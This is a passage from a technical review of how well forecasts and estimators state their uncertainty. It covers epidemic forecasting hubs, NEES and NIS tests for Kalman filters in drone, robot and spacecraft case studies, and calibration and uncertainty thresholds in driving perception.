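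Cramer and colleagues chose measures that are easy to compute from quantiles. The WIS needs no assumption about the tails, and its penalty for a distant outcome grows only in proportion to the distance. However, it gives nearly the same score to a forecaster who thought 1,500 cases unlikely and one who thought it impossible, provided their stated quantiles agree. Entropy, like log loss, depends on probabilities that the quantiles leave unstated. Interval width is a practical substitute for entropy and is also available before the outcome.

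### Forecasts of deaths

Deaths from COVID-19 lag behind reported cases, so forecasters can often anticipate a rise in deaths. Cramer and colleagues evaluated 28 models over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. The table shows results for the 50 states, averaged over forecasts one to four weeks ahead.

| Forecast | Coverage, 95% intervals | Coverage, 50% intervals | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
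| Ensemble | 90% | 53% | 0.61 |
| No-change baseline | 88% | 51% | 1.00 |
| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | 91% | 70% | 0.83 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 52% | 22% | 0.75 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 87% | 46% | 3.17 |

The ensemble's coverage was much better than for cases. The individual models show why both coverage and WIS are necessary. USC-SI_kJalpha was severely overconfident, yet it beat the baseline on WIS because its central estimates were good. The epiforecasts model had coverage almost as good as the baseline's, but its WIS was three times as high and the average error of its central estimates was 2.7 times as high. DeepGLEAM's intervals were too wide at the 50% level and slightly too narrow at 95%, so neither "overconfident" nor "underconfident" describes its whole distribution.

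Cramer and colleagues examined individual states in four waves to see how the ensemble performed when deaths changed quickly. In some states, including North Dakota and Florida, its 95% intervals covered less than 80% of outcomes. In others, including Louisiana and Michigan, coverage was at least 95%, although the forecasts were first too low and then too high. The intervals there were wide enough to contain this bias, so coverage alone would not have revealed it.

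### Influenza: how failures concentrate in a few weeks

The CDC runs a similar collaboration for influenza, called FluSight. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) scored FluSight's forecasts of weekly hospital admissions in the 50 states, Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico. The table shows the coverage of the ensemble's 95% intervals.

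| Season | Weeks ahead | Average coverage | Share of weeks with coverage of 90% or more | Coverage in the worst week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 1 | 89.3% | 56% | 75% |
| 2021–22 | 4 | 83.3% | 39% | 62% |
| 2022–23 | 1 | 85.8% | 65% | 29% |
| 2022–23 | 4 | 77.9% | 61% | 15% |

(The paper's discussion gives slightly different averages, falling from 89.6 to 83.7% in the earlier season and from 85.7 to 77.9% in the later one.)

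The later season had lower average coverage but more weeks with good coverage, so its failures must have been concentrated in fewer weeks. If every week counts equally, four-week forecasts in the remaining 39% of weeks had an average coverage of about 43 to 59%. In 2021–22, average coverage in the weeks without good coverage was 73 to 79%, so the shortfall was milder and more evenly spread. Admissions rose sharply in October and November 2022 and peaked in early December, and the worst week for one-week forecasts was in late November. The only model with coverage above 80% from October to January relied on human judgement, and it did not submit enough forecasts for the full evaluation.

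Good calibration in one season did not guarantee good calibration in the next. The intervals of UMass-trends_ensemble covered 96 to 98% of outcomes in 2021–22, depending on the horizon, but only 86 to 91% a year later.

Misjudged growth rates may explain part of the decline in coverage at longer horizons. If admissions grow 22% a week faster than forecast, they will be 1.22 times the forecast after one week and 2.2 times after four, so the error quadruples on a logarithmic scale. On the same scale, intervals based on independent weekly fluctuations only double in width, because such fluctuations partly cancel. For deaths, where case reports show growth in advance, most models' coverage hardly changed between one and four weeks.

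### Contexts that only hindsight reveals

Lopez and colleagues use a definition of a peak that depends on the decline that follows it, so a forecaster at the top of a wave doesn't yet know that it is the top. Such labels are useful for diagnosing past failures, but an operator can't use them to decide whether to trust today's forecast.

Choosing contexts by their outcome can also make a calibrated forecast look miscalibrated. Suppose an evaluator keeps only the weeks whose case counts fell in the top 16% of a calibrated forecast's distribution. A 95% interval misses the top 2.5%, so it covers 13.5/16, or 84%, of these outcomes. All the misses are underpredictions, even though the forecast has no bias. Cramer and colleagues warn that scoring only the turning points also rewards models that constantly predict dramatic changes.

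This effect can't explain the overall overconfidence, because the case ensemble covered only 80% of outcomes across all weeks, with no selection by phase. But it probably exaggerates the difference between phases. Growth is partly predictable, so labelling weeks by $R_t$ selects less strongly for surprises than the example does.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by defining contexts from data available on the day of the forecast, such as whether reported cases had risen for two weeks. A calibrated forecast should then have 95% coverage in each context. The weeks just before a peak would belong to the growth context, and a good forecaster would have to allow for the possibility that the peak is near. Lopez and colleagues note that the phase can be estimated in real time and suggest that doing so could improve ensembles.

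### Shared surprises and revised data

Millions of forecasts amount to far fewer independent cases, so the results are less certain than they appear. A new variant throws off forecasts for neighbouring states in the same weeks, and four-week forecasts issued a week apart overlap by three weeks. In the influenza results, misses clustered strongly. With 52 independent forecasts a week, weekly coverage would typically vary by about 5 percentage points around its average of 86%, but it fell to 29%. Lopez and colleagues also found that the ensemble's relative WIS was similar in neighbouring states. The finding that coverage falls sharply during growth therefore rests on a few national waves.

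Health departments also revised the "true" outcomes after publication, adding late reports, moving cases between dates and changing what counted as a case. Of the weeks Lopez and colleagues checked, 17% had at least one day with a revised count. Leaving these weeks out made essentially no difference to their comparison of WIS between phases, so revisions are unlikely to explain the result. For influenza, 94% of the updates for states and territories in 2021–22 and 83% in 2022–23 changed the count by fewer than ten admissions.

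Revisions also affect tests of new methods on old data, because the final record contains corrections that forecasters lacked at the time. A method given the final count for the previous week has an easier task than one given the first, incomplete report, so its coverage will tend to look better.

### Newer methods at turning points

Osthus and colleagues trained neural networks on simulated outbreaks and past outbreaks of other respiratory diseases, without COVID-19 data. Over roughly the period that Lopez and colleagues studied, the 95% intervals of all eight versions of the networks covered 84 to 88% of outcomes, compared with 80% for the ensemble. But the networks used finalised data, and the team built its simulator after the pandemic. Coverage was close to nominal one week ahead and lower four weeks ahead, as in the older forecasts.

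The study breaks down error and WIS by phase, but not coverage. Some versions forecast each virus variant separately and added up the results, though delays in reporting variants would have ruled them out in real time. These versions did clearly better than the others when cases were falling or about to fall, and about the same when cases were rising or about to rise. The higher overall coverage could therefore come mostly from quiet weeks.

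Murph, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting*, ran a fairer test, using the data as they stood on each forecast date. Their method compares the last five weeks of cases with thousands of simulated outbreak segments and forecasts the median of what followed the closest matches. It sets the interval width from its own recent errors, separately for each horizon. Across all forecasts from August 2020 onwards, coverage was close to nominal, slightly too high for intervals up to the 70% level and slightly too low for those at 80% and above.

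That improves on most of the original case forecasts, though the intervals were often wide, and it does not show that coverage was good at turning points. Such coverage errors can come from pooling underconfident and overconfident contexts, as in the example of close range and night rain, or from a distribution of the wrong shape. Intervals based on recent errors also widen only after those errors have grown, as with the online adjustment of intervals. Murph and colleagues report that their method failed to forecast a dip in cases just before October 2020.

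Real-time forecasts from Australia give more direct evidence about peaks. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* (Moss, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated about 100,000 predictions of daily cases from July 2020 to December 2022. The ensemble was well calibrated while case numbers were low, and its 50% intervals contained almost exactly half of the outcomes. It became overconfident in the first Omicron wave, when cases surged and then fell quickly, and was slightly underconfident in the later Omicron waves. Forecasts made two to four weeks before a peak tended to be too low, while those made within a week of it tended to be too high.

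The Australian team did anticipate one turning point. In early June 2022, reported cases were falling in every state and territory, and the forecasts predicted a further fall. On 16 June the team received genetic data from New South Wales that showed how much faster the BA.5 variant was spreading than its predecessors. After the team built this advantage into the models, the next forecasts predicted a rise everywhere, although case counts were not yet rising. Cases began to rise later that month and peaked in July.

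## Tracking and navigation: errors against stated covariance

Systems that track a drone or steer a spacecraft also make forecasts and correct each one when the next sensor reading arrives. Engineers check the forecasts' stated uncertainty with two statistics. NEES (normalised estimation error squared) compares the error in the estimated position with its stated uncertainty, so it requires the true position. NIS (normalised innovation squared) compares the error in the predicted sensor reading with its stated uncertainty, so it can be computed without the true position. In a simulated test of one drone tracker, NEES showed severe overconfidence while NIS suggested underconfidence.

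### How a filter arrives at its stated uncertainty

Most of these systems use a Kalman filter or a variant. The filter keeps an estimate of a state, such as position and velocity, and a covariance matrix $P$. The diagonal entries of $P$ are the variances of the errors, and the other entries describe how errors in different quantities vary together.

In each cycle, the filter first predicts the new state from a motion model and enlarges the covariance because the model is imperfect. It then subtracts the predicted reading from the actual one. This difference is the innovation, and the gain sets what fraction of it the filter adds to its estimate.

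For example, suppose a filter tracks the distance to the car ahead with a variance of 1 m². Predicting the next moment adds 1 m², which makes 2 m². If the sensor's noise also has a variance of 2 m², the innovation should have a variance of 4 m². The gain is 2/4, so an innovation of 3 m moves the estimate by 1.5 m, and the variance after the update is 1 m² again. In general,

$$P^- = FPF^\top + Q,\quad S = HP^-H^\top + R,\quad K = P^-H^\top S^{-1},\quad P^+ = P^- - KSK^\top,$$

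where $F$ is the motion model, $Q$ the added uncertainty, $H$ the conversion from state to reading, $R$ the covariance of the sensor noise, $S$ the stated covariance of the innovation and $K$ the gain.

None of these formulas contains the readings. In the example, the stated standard deviation stays at 1 m after every update, even if the innovations suddenly become ten times as large. Entropy stays constant too, as it did for the distance estimator in night rain. Many trackers use an extended Kalman filter, which approximates curved relations by straight lines. Its covariance depends on the estimated position, but large innovations do not directly increase it.

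### NEES, NIS and the two-sided test

Let $e$ be the error in an $n$-dimensional state and $\nu$ the innovation for a reading with $m$ components. Then

$$\text{NEES} = e^\top P^{-1} e, \qquad \text{NIS} = \nu^\top S^{-1} \nu.$$

For a single quantity, NEES is the squared standardised error. For several quantities, it also accounts for the correlations between them. If a filter states a standard deviation of 1 m in each of two directions, with a correlation of 0.9, an error of +1 m in both gives a NEES of 1.05. An error of +1 m in one and −1 m in the other gives 20, although each error is still only one standard deviation.

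If the filter's model is correct, NEES follows a chi-squared distribution with $n$ degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of the squares of $n$ independent standard normal variables. Its mean is $n$ and its variance is $2n$. NIS follows the same distribution with $m$ in place of $n$.

*Weak in the NEES?* (Chen, Heckman and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual test, in which an engineer simulates many runs, averages the normalized estimation error squared (NEES) across them at each time step, and checks whether the average lies between two bounds. For a four-dimensional state and 50 runs, the 95% bounds are 3.25 and 4.82. An average above the upper bound means the stated covariance is too small and the filter is overconfident, while one below the lower bound means it is underconfident.

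Outside simulations the true state is often unknown. Griebel, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic*, describe the standard alternative for a running system, which is to average NIS over a window of recent readings. They warn that this average means little when conditions change so fast that only a few readings are available. With three-component readings, the 95% bounds on the average are 1.68 and 4.70 for a window of 10, and 2.54 and 3.50 for a window of 100. With ten readings, innovations must be about 25% larger than the stated covariance implies before the expected average reaches the upper bound.

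### NEES as log loss minus entropy

NEES is directly related to the log loss minus entropy of earlier sections. For a Gaussian forecast of an $n$-dimensional state with covariance $P$, the log loss is

$$-\log f(x) = \tfrac12\log\bigl((2\pi)^n|P|\bigr) + \tfrac12\,e^\top P^{-1}e.$$

If errors really have covariance $P$, the last term averages $n/2$, so the entropy is

$$H = \tfrac12\log\bigl((2\pi)^n|P|\bigr) + \tfrac{n}{2}.$$

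Subtracting and averaging gives

$$\Delta = \tfrac12\bigl(\overline{\text{NEES}} - n\bigr),$$

which for $n=1$ is the earlier formula with standardised errors. The same steps show that half of (mean NIS minus $m$) is the log loss minus entropy of the filter's forecast of its next reading. Neither value can fall below minus half the number of dimensions.

### A drone tracker with opposite errors

*5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (Gurung, Sathananthan and Pokhrel, 2026) simulates a mobile-phone network that also works as a radar. A phone on the ground transmits a routine signal, a drone reflects it, and a base station 130 m from the phone receives the echo. Every 0.64 seconds, the base station measures the length of the echo's path, how fast that length is changing, and the direction of the drone. An extended Kalman filter uses these measurements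 to estimate a four-dimensional state, the drone's horizontal position and velocity. The set-up cannot measure height, so the filter assumes 55 m.

The drone flew one straight path past the base station, and the team repeated the flight five times with different random noise.

| | Expected mean | Observed mean | Log loss minus entropy | Lowest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEES (position and velocity) | 4 | 23.29 | +9.65 | −2 |
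| NIS (next reading) | 3 | 0.55 | −1.23 | −1.5 |

The difference for the state is about 9.6 nats, the unit of log loss with natural logarithms. The mean squared error, measured against the stated covariance, was 5.8 times what it should have been. If the errors were Gaussian and their variance was too large by that factor in every direction, a region meant to contain the true state 95% of the time would contain it only about 20% of the time. The innovations for the readings were typically less than half their stated size.

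All five runs repeat the same flight, so the exact figures may not apply to other flights. But noise is unlikely to explain such a large difference from the expected values.

### How a filter can predict its readings well and its position badly

Gurung and colleagues trace much of the conflict to a bias in the measured path length. The measurements were about 8 m too short on average, with a scatter of only 2.3 m, while the filter assumed unbiased noise with a standard deviation of 8 m.

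A simpler case shows how this produces opposite results. Suppose a filter estimates a fixed distance by averaging 20 readings with the same bias, scatter and assumed noise. The estimate is also about 8 m too short, but the filter treats the errors as independent, so its stated standard deviation shrinks to $8/\sqrt{20} = 1.8$ m. Mean NEES is then 20.1 instead of 1. The next reading has the same bias as the estimate, so the two differ only by the scatter, and mean NIS is 0.08 instead of 1. The average innovation is zero, so it does not reveal the bias either.

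Changing the assumed sensor noise cannot bring both NIS and NEES to 1. Reducing it to the true scatter of 2.3 m brings NIS to 1 but raises NEES to 243. Bringing NEES to 1 requires an assumed noise of about 36 m, and NIS then falls to 0.004. Gurung and colleagues make the same argument about their tracker and conclude that the problem is what the filter's model leaves out.

They also blame the assumption of constant velocity and fixed height. That explanation is weaker for this test, because the simulated drone flew at constant speed and at the assumed height. But when the team set the assumed height to 15 m, one component of the horizontal error rose from 7.3 to 33.7 m, because the filter placed the drone further away to account for the length of the path.

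The tracker rejects readings that differ too much from its prediction, which may also have lowered NIS. It followed the drone in only 54% of the intervals in which the drone was observable. Gurung and colleagues attribute the gaps to scattered direction measurements that the tracker rejected. If they averaged NIS over accepted readings only, the average excludes the largest innovations.

An operator with only NIS would conclude that this filter was too cautious. The obvious response, reducing the assumed sensor noise, would make it more overconfident about position. A high NIS is good evidence that something is wrong, but a normal or low NIS does not show that the position is as accurate as stated. Checking the accuracy requires a reference position, such as a satellite fix from a cooperating drone, or another sensor whose errors have a different cause.

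Agreement between repeated runs has the same weakness. In a later experiment with a receiver that could also measure elevation angles, the drone's estimated final height was between 48.9 and 49.3 m across five runs, but the true height was 55 m. With the original receiver and a second phone in a different place, the estimate was 55.3 m with the same small spread.

Gurung and colleagues advise against using the original filter's uncertainty to decide which readings to accept or how to combine its output with other data. In offline simulations of the improved set-ups, mean NEES was about 3.5 and 4.3, which they describe as consistent. If NEES covered all six components of the state, its expected value would be 6, so these lower means would make the filters somewhat underconfident.

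### A walking robot and the share of time within bounds

Evaluators sometimes report how often NEES falls within its bounds instead of its average. *CoCo-InEKF* (Baumgartner, Müller and colleagues, 2026) does this for a two-legged robot that estimates its own motion from joint angles and a motion sensor. Filters of this kind usually treat each contact point on a foot as either fixed to the ground or free. In CoCo-InEKF, a neural network outputs a covariance for each point's velocity, so the filter can also represent a foot that slips in one direction.

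The team simulated 100 dance sequences and computed NEES jointly over the nine dimensions of position, orientation and velocity. A consistent filter's NEES would fall between the 95% bounds of 2.7 and 19 at 95% of time steps.

| Filter | Share of time steps within the bounds | Velocity error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned covariances | 52.1% | 0.046 |
| True contacts supplied | 37.7% | 0.176 |
| Learned on/off contacts (two versions) | 18.2% and 18.4% | 0.123 and 0.121 |
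| Rule-based contacts | 20.3% | 2.675 |

The learned covariances helped, even though Baumgartner and colleagues trained the network only to reduce velocity errors. But the new filter was still outside the bounds almost half the time. A plot of NEES over time shows whether a filter is over- or underconfident, which the share within the bounds, like ECE, does not. The filters with learned on/off or rule-based contacts were underconfident in most sequences. The rule-based filter also had by far the largest velocity error, so an underconfident filter is not necessarily accurate.

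### Gyroscope corrections that became underconfident

Overconfidence was the main failure in most of the earlier cases. De Lucas Alvarez, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation*, instead report underconfidence in a neural network that corrects a spacecraft's gyroscope.

A gyroscope measures how fast the spacecraft rotates, so small constant errors in its readings accumulate in the calculated orientation. In 100 simulated flight logs of about 3.2 hours each, the orientation calculated from the gyroscope alone drifted by 27 to 31 degrees. Star trackers, which determine orientation from images of the stars, do not drift, but they are noisier and update less often. The network takes one second of readings from the gyroscope and two star trackers and outputs a correction and a variance for each of three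 axes. A conventional filter is meant to receive the corrected gyroscope readings, but the study evaluated the corrections before that stage.

On undisturbed test data, the correction reduced the average rate error from 0.0066 to 0.0006 degrees per second. Coverage was 63.8% within one stated standard deviation and 94.75% within two, against 68.3% and 95.4% for a Gaussian. If the errors are Gaussian, they were 3 to 10% larger than stated, which is slight overconfidence. (The paper calls this result "conservatively calibrated" but elsewhere describes the stated uncertainty as too low. Its figures support the second description.)

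Mean entropy was −0.54, which for a single Gaussian quantity corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.14. That is far above the actual errors in degrees per second, so the network's outputs must be in rescaled units.

The team then disturbed the sensor data at three intensities. The settings for noise, vibration and bias are scales without stated units.

| Disturbance | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
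| Noise correlated over time, both sensor types | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Vibration at 0.5 to 3.8 Hz | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Sudden extra gyroscope bias | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Extra gyroscope drift, per second | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Length of star-tracker freezes | 2 s | 5 s | 15 s |

As the disturbances grew stronger, the predicted variance and entropy rose and the standardised errors moved closer to zero. The stated uncertainty had therefore grown more than the errors, and the network had gone from slightly overconfident to underconfident, so an operator would have been wrong to take the rising entropy as a sign of overconfidence.

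De Lucas Alvarez and colleagues show the standardised errors only in plots. They report no coverage or log loss for the disturbed data, so the size of the underconfidence is unknown.

For a single Gaussian output, entropy always rises with variance, so both rank the cases identically and variance has no real advantage in separating the intensities. According to a caption in the paper, predicted variance separates them more clearly than entropy, but this apparent difference might come from how the plots combine the three axes. The distributions of both measures overlapped between intensities.

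Disagreement among five separately trained networks separated the intensities much better, with very little overlap. It can flag unfamiliar data, but it doesn't show whether the stated uncertainty is too large or too small. Adding this disagreement to the predicted variance, the usual next step, would have made the stated uncertainty even larger here.

**Limitations.** The disturbances are synthetic, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the ensembles were trained on them. One passage says disturbed data was excluded from training, while another describes retraining the ensembles with it. If the networks did train on disturbed data, their disagreement is not a response to unfamiliar data.

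How the team treated the target matters more for the finding of underconfidence. They kept the target correction unchanged during that retraining because they wanted to test uncertainty, not accuracy. In operation, a gyroscope with an extra bias would need a larger correction. If the standardised errors also use the unchanged target, they omit this additional error, and the stated uncertainty could be less excessive in operation than they suggest, or even too small.

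The team also traced how much each input contributed to the outputs. The variance depended almost entirely on the gyroscope readings and very little on the star trackers. A frozen star tracker alone might therefore hardly change the stated uncertainty. The results do not show whether this happens, because the team reports them by the intensity of the disturbance and not by its type.

### What wrong uncertainty costs

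Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) show how a stated uncertainty affects later decisions in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*. Their network locates the four corners of a runway in a camera image and gives a standard deviation for each coordinate. The network was slightly overconfident on 1,261 validation images, and they suggest increasing every standard deviation by about 20% for safety-critical use.

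If errors are Gaussian and 20% larger than stated, 90% intervals cover 83% of outcomes, and widening the intervals by 20% restores 90% coverage. But the 20% figure comes from images taken under ordinary conditions and, like a temperature fitted on clean images, may not suit other conditions.

The landing system also has a label-free test, which finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the eight corner coordinates and checks whether the remaining discrepancies are too large for the stated uncertainty. Fitting six numbers for position and orientation to eight coordinates leaves the test statistic with two degrees of freedom. If the threshold is set for a false-alarm rate of 1% but true errors are $r$ times the stated ones, the actual rate is $0.01^{1/r^2}$, which is 4% for $r=1.2$ and 32% for $r=2$. If true errors are half as large as stated, false alarms practically disappear,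 but a faulty corner has to be displaced twice as far to trigger the test as it would if the stated errors were correct.

Valentin and colleagues describe these effects too, but recommend slight underconfidence because, they say, it keeps the test sensitive while causing more false alarms. This contradicts their description, since underconfidence means larger stated uncertainties, which make this test less sensitive. The test also shares a weakness with NIS. If all four corners are wrong in the same way, some position of the aircraft still fits them, and the test misses the fault.

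Underconfidence causes needless alarms in systems that raise an alarm when the stated uncertainty exceeds a limit. Suppose an aircraft must abandon its approach if the stated standard deviation of its lateral position is above 2 m. If the stated value is 3 m but the true value is 1 m, the aircraft abandons a landing it could have made safely.

Underconfidence also wastes data. A filter weights each source by the inverse of its stated variance. Suppose two position sensors have independent errors of 1 m and 2 m. With correct variances, the combined error is 0.89 m. If the better sensor's stated error is 3 m instead of 1 m, its weight falls from 80% to 31% and the combined error rises to 1.42 m, which is worse than the 1 m error from using that sensor alone.

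## Driving perception by weather, light and distance

Every automated vehicle has an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which its manufacturer intends it to drive. Safety engineers divide an ODD into operational contexts by combining a few properties of the surroundings. For example, rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night give eight operational contexts.

A single error rate for the whole operational design domain (ODD) is an average weighted by how often each situation occurs in the test data. It is wrong for a vehicle that meets a different mix of situations, and it hardly changes when a detector fails in a rare situation. Most of the studies below measure error rates in each situation but don't check whether the model's probabilities match those rates. Only the last, on highway traffic, tests a model's predictive distribution.

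### How CUBICS estimates performance in each situation

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) describe a method for estimating how reliable one component of a vehicle is in each situation. They tested it on YOLOv12, a network that draws boxes around objects in camera images, using the 10,000 validation images of the BDD100K driving dataset. Each person in an image counts as one trial, which succeeds if the network detects the person. The success rate is called recall.

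With $r$ people detected and $s$ missed in a situation, the estimate $E$ and its uncertainty $u$ are

$$E = \frac{r + aW}{r+s+W}, \qquad u = \frac{W}{r+s+W},$$

where $a$ is the recall assumed before any data arrive and $W$ is the weight of that assumption. With $a=0.5$ and $W=2$, the formula adds one imaginary detection and one imaginary miss to the real counts. The uncertainty depends only on the number of cases, so it is not a standard error.

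| Situation | People | Detected | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The failure in fog at dawn or dusk does not show in the pooled estimate, because the 22 people in those conditions make up less than 0.1% of the data. Leaving them out would change pooled recall by only 0.04 percentage points.

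Despite the small sample, the same model gives a 95% range of 10 to 44% for recall in fog at dawn or dusk, well below the pooled 65%. Herd and colleagues nevertheless class this situation as one where recall looks adequate but needs more testing, which is hard to reconcile with 5 detections out of 22. A better reason for caution than the sample size is that several of the 22 people may appear in the same image, which would make the range too narrow.

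When data are very scarce, the prior assumption $a$ largely determines the estimate. The test images contained one truck in fog at night, and the network missed it. The raw recall is 0%, while the formula gives 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67. For people in fog at dawn or dusk, changing $a$ from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the estimate from 0.22 to 0.28. The same change has almost no effect on clear days.

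CUBICS can also combine the situations into one overall estimate, weighting each by how often it occurs. For detecting people, this gives the same recall as pooling (0.653) but about 21 times the uncertainty. Herd and colleagues conclude that the pooled estimate can be overconfident. However, when the weights come from the same data, both estimates equal the number of people detected divided by the number present, so they have the same sampling error of about 0.3 percentage points. The extra uncertainty comes from the method's rules for combining situations. Pooling becomes a problem when the vehicle encounters a different mix of situations from the one in the data.

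None of this tests the detector's confidence. YOLOv12 gives a confidence score only for the boxes it draws, so it gives none for a person it misses. Low recall in fog shows that the detector is unreliable there, but not that it is overconfident.

### Cases assigned to the wrong situation

A vehicle's situation may be uncertain, so CUBICS divides each case among the possible situations according to their probabilities. If the vehicle estimates a probability of 0.8 for fog and 0.2 for clear weather, a missed person adds 0.8 to the count of misses in fog and 0.2 to the count in clear weather.

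Dividing each case among situations according to their probabilities blurs the differences between situations, even when the probabilities are correct. Suppose fog and clear weather are equally common, recall is 25% in fog and 65% in clear weather, and the vehicle always assigns a probability of 0.8 to the true situation. The recall estimates then approach 33% for fog and 57% for clear weather. The published experiments do not test this effect, because they assign each case entirely to one situation.

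Herd and colleagues tested outright mistakes by moving up to 50% of the clear-day cases into a bad-weather situation. The estimate for snowy nights changed moderately because that situation had plenty of data, but the estimate for fog at dawn or dusk was much more sensitive. The table shows what the formula gives if the moved cases have the usual clear-day recall.

| Clear-day cases moved | Wrong cases added | Estimated recall in fog at dawn or dusk | Uncertainty |
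|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| 1% | 42 | 0.51 | 0.030 |
| 10% | 424 | 0.63 | 0.0045 |
| 50% | 2,121 | 0.65 | 0.0009 |

Clear-day cases are 193 times as common as foggy ones, so if a weather classifier mislabels 1% of them as foggy, they will outnumber the real foggy cases by almost two to one. A classifier with 99% accuracy could therefore still ruin the estimate for a rare situation.

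The paper claims that uncertainty increases as wrong evidence accumulates, so assigning cases to the wrong situation does not make estimates falsely precise. Its formula implies the opposite for the situation that receives those cases, because every added case lowers the uncertainty $u$. Herd and colleagues also report that the ranking of situations by risk stayed the same, but once about 3% of the clear-day cases are misassigned, the estimate for fog at dawn or dusk exceeds the 0.58 for rainy nights.

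Misassigned cases also distort coverage, since clear-weather cases labelled "fog" pull the coverage measured for fog towards the clear-weather value. An evaluator can estimate how common they are by manually checking a sample of the recordings labelled "fog".

Finer divisions of the ODD also leave fewer cases in each situation. Six properties with four values each would give 4,096 situations, or about six people per situation in this dataset. Herd and colleagues list this growth in the number of situations as a limitation. They also note that the method never discounts old observations, so its estimates can become outdated if the detector's performance drifts.

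### An uncertainty threshold under new conditions

Some systems discard detections whose uncertainty is above a threshold. Developers use recorded data to choose a threshold that leaves only a small share of wrong detections among those kept. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested whether such a threshold still keeps that share small in other conditions. Their detectors find cars in data from LiDAR, a laser scanner that records the surroundings as a cloud of points.

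Each detector combines four networks and produces two uncertainty scores. The spatial score rises as the networks disagree more about a car's position and size. The existence score rises as the networks become less confident, on average, that a car is present. The study measures how often accepted detections are wrong, but it does not measure over- or underconfidence directly because neither score is a calibrated probability.

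For each frame (one point cloud), Patel and Jung calculate the share of accepted detections that are wrong, then average these shares over frames. On data from one condition, they choose a threshold that should keep this average within a limit with at least 95% probability. They then apply the threshold in another condition and decide whether the data show that the limit holds, show that it fails, or are inconclusive. They repeat this for five random splits of the recordings.

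They compared near cars with far cars, clear weather with rain, and KITTI with nuScenes, two public datasets. They trained a separate detector on each dataset, so the sensor, the location and the detector all changed at once in that comparison.

If every frame counts as independent, many thresholds failed:

- At a limit of 1% wrong detections, the spatial threshold from nuScenes failed on KITTI in all five divisions.
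- At the same limit, one threshold moved from near to far cars failed in one division, and one moved from far to near cars failed in three. No threshold failed after a change of weather.
- At a looser limit of 10%, at least one of the two scores failed in four or more divisions when the threshold moved from near to far cars or from clear weather to rain. In the opposite directions, the limit held in all five.

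A threshold can meet the limit by rejecting almost everything, because a frame with no accepted detections counts as zero errors. At the 1% limit, the thresholds that passed in a new condition accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. Each rejected correct detection leaves a real car out of the motion planner's input, so Patel and Jung recommend a second limit on missed cars.

### What a ranking measure missed

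Researchers often evaluate uncertainty scores with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 1 means the scores separate wrong from correct detections perfectly, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance. The table shows four changes after which a threshold chosen at the 10% limit accepted too many wrong detections.

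| Change | Score | AUROC | Wrong detections before the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | Spatial | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | Spatial | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | Existence | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | Spatial | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

AUROC fell with distance but rose slightly in rain and considerably from nuScenes to KITTI. AUROC measures only how well the score ranks detections, not how many are wrong.

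The rain result follows from this. Suppose a threshold accepts a share $a$ of correct detections and a share $b$ of wrong ones. If a share $w$ of all detections are wrong, the share among accepted detections is

$$\frac{wb}{wb + (1-w)a}.$$

In clear weather, $w$ was 0.33 and about 12% of accepted detections were wrong, which implies $b/a = 0.28$. With the same ratio and $w=0.42$, the formula gives 17%, which matches what Patel and Jung measured in rain. The score worked as well in rain as in clear weather, but there were more errors to catch. The average over frames rose more steeply, from 9% to 17%, because the wrong detections were also distributed differently among the frames.

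Spatial scores were lower overall on KITTI than on nuScenes. The median for correct detections fell from 0.23 to 0.12, so a threshold suited to nuScenes was too lenient for KITTI, where it accepted about 25% of wrong detections, compared with 8% on nuScenes.

Rain may not have caused the higher error rate. The rainy recordings also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic. The weather label only shows that the word "rain" appears in a recording's description, so it does not distinguish a downpour from a wet road.

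### Why thousands of frames were not enough

The results above come from treating frames as independent, but successive nuScenes frames are half a second apart and show mostly the same cars from nearly the same position. Patel and Jung therefore repeated the analysis with each continuous recording as one unit. The number of transfers with a definite outcome fell from 168 to 5 out of 240, and in all five the 10% limit held. At the 1% limit, the data do not show whether any threshold still worked in its new condition.

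They also calculated the minimum number of recordings needed. If the true error rate is just above a limit $\alpha$, and each independent recording is either free of wrong accepted detections or contains nothing else, the chance that $n$ recordings are all free of errors is about $(1-\alpha)^n$. This chance has to be no more than the permitted error probability $\delta$, so

$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

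At a limit of 1%, choosing a threshold with $\delta = 0.05$ requires at least 299 recordings. Testing it requires another 368, because the test uses $\delta = 0.025$. Each condition needs this many recordings, and more if any of them contains an error. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, only 24 of which show rain in daylight, and the KITTI set has 45.

### Separating overconfident from underconfident error estimates

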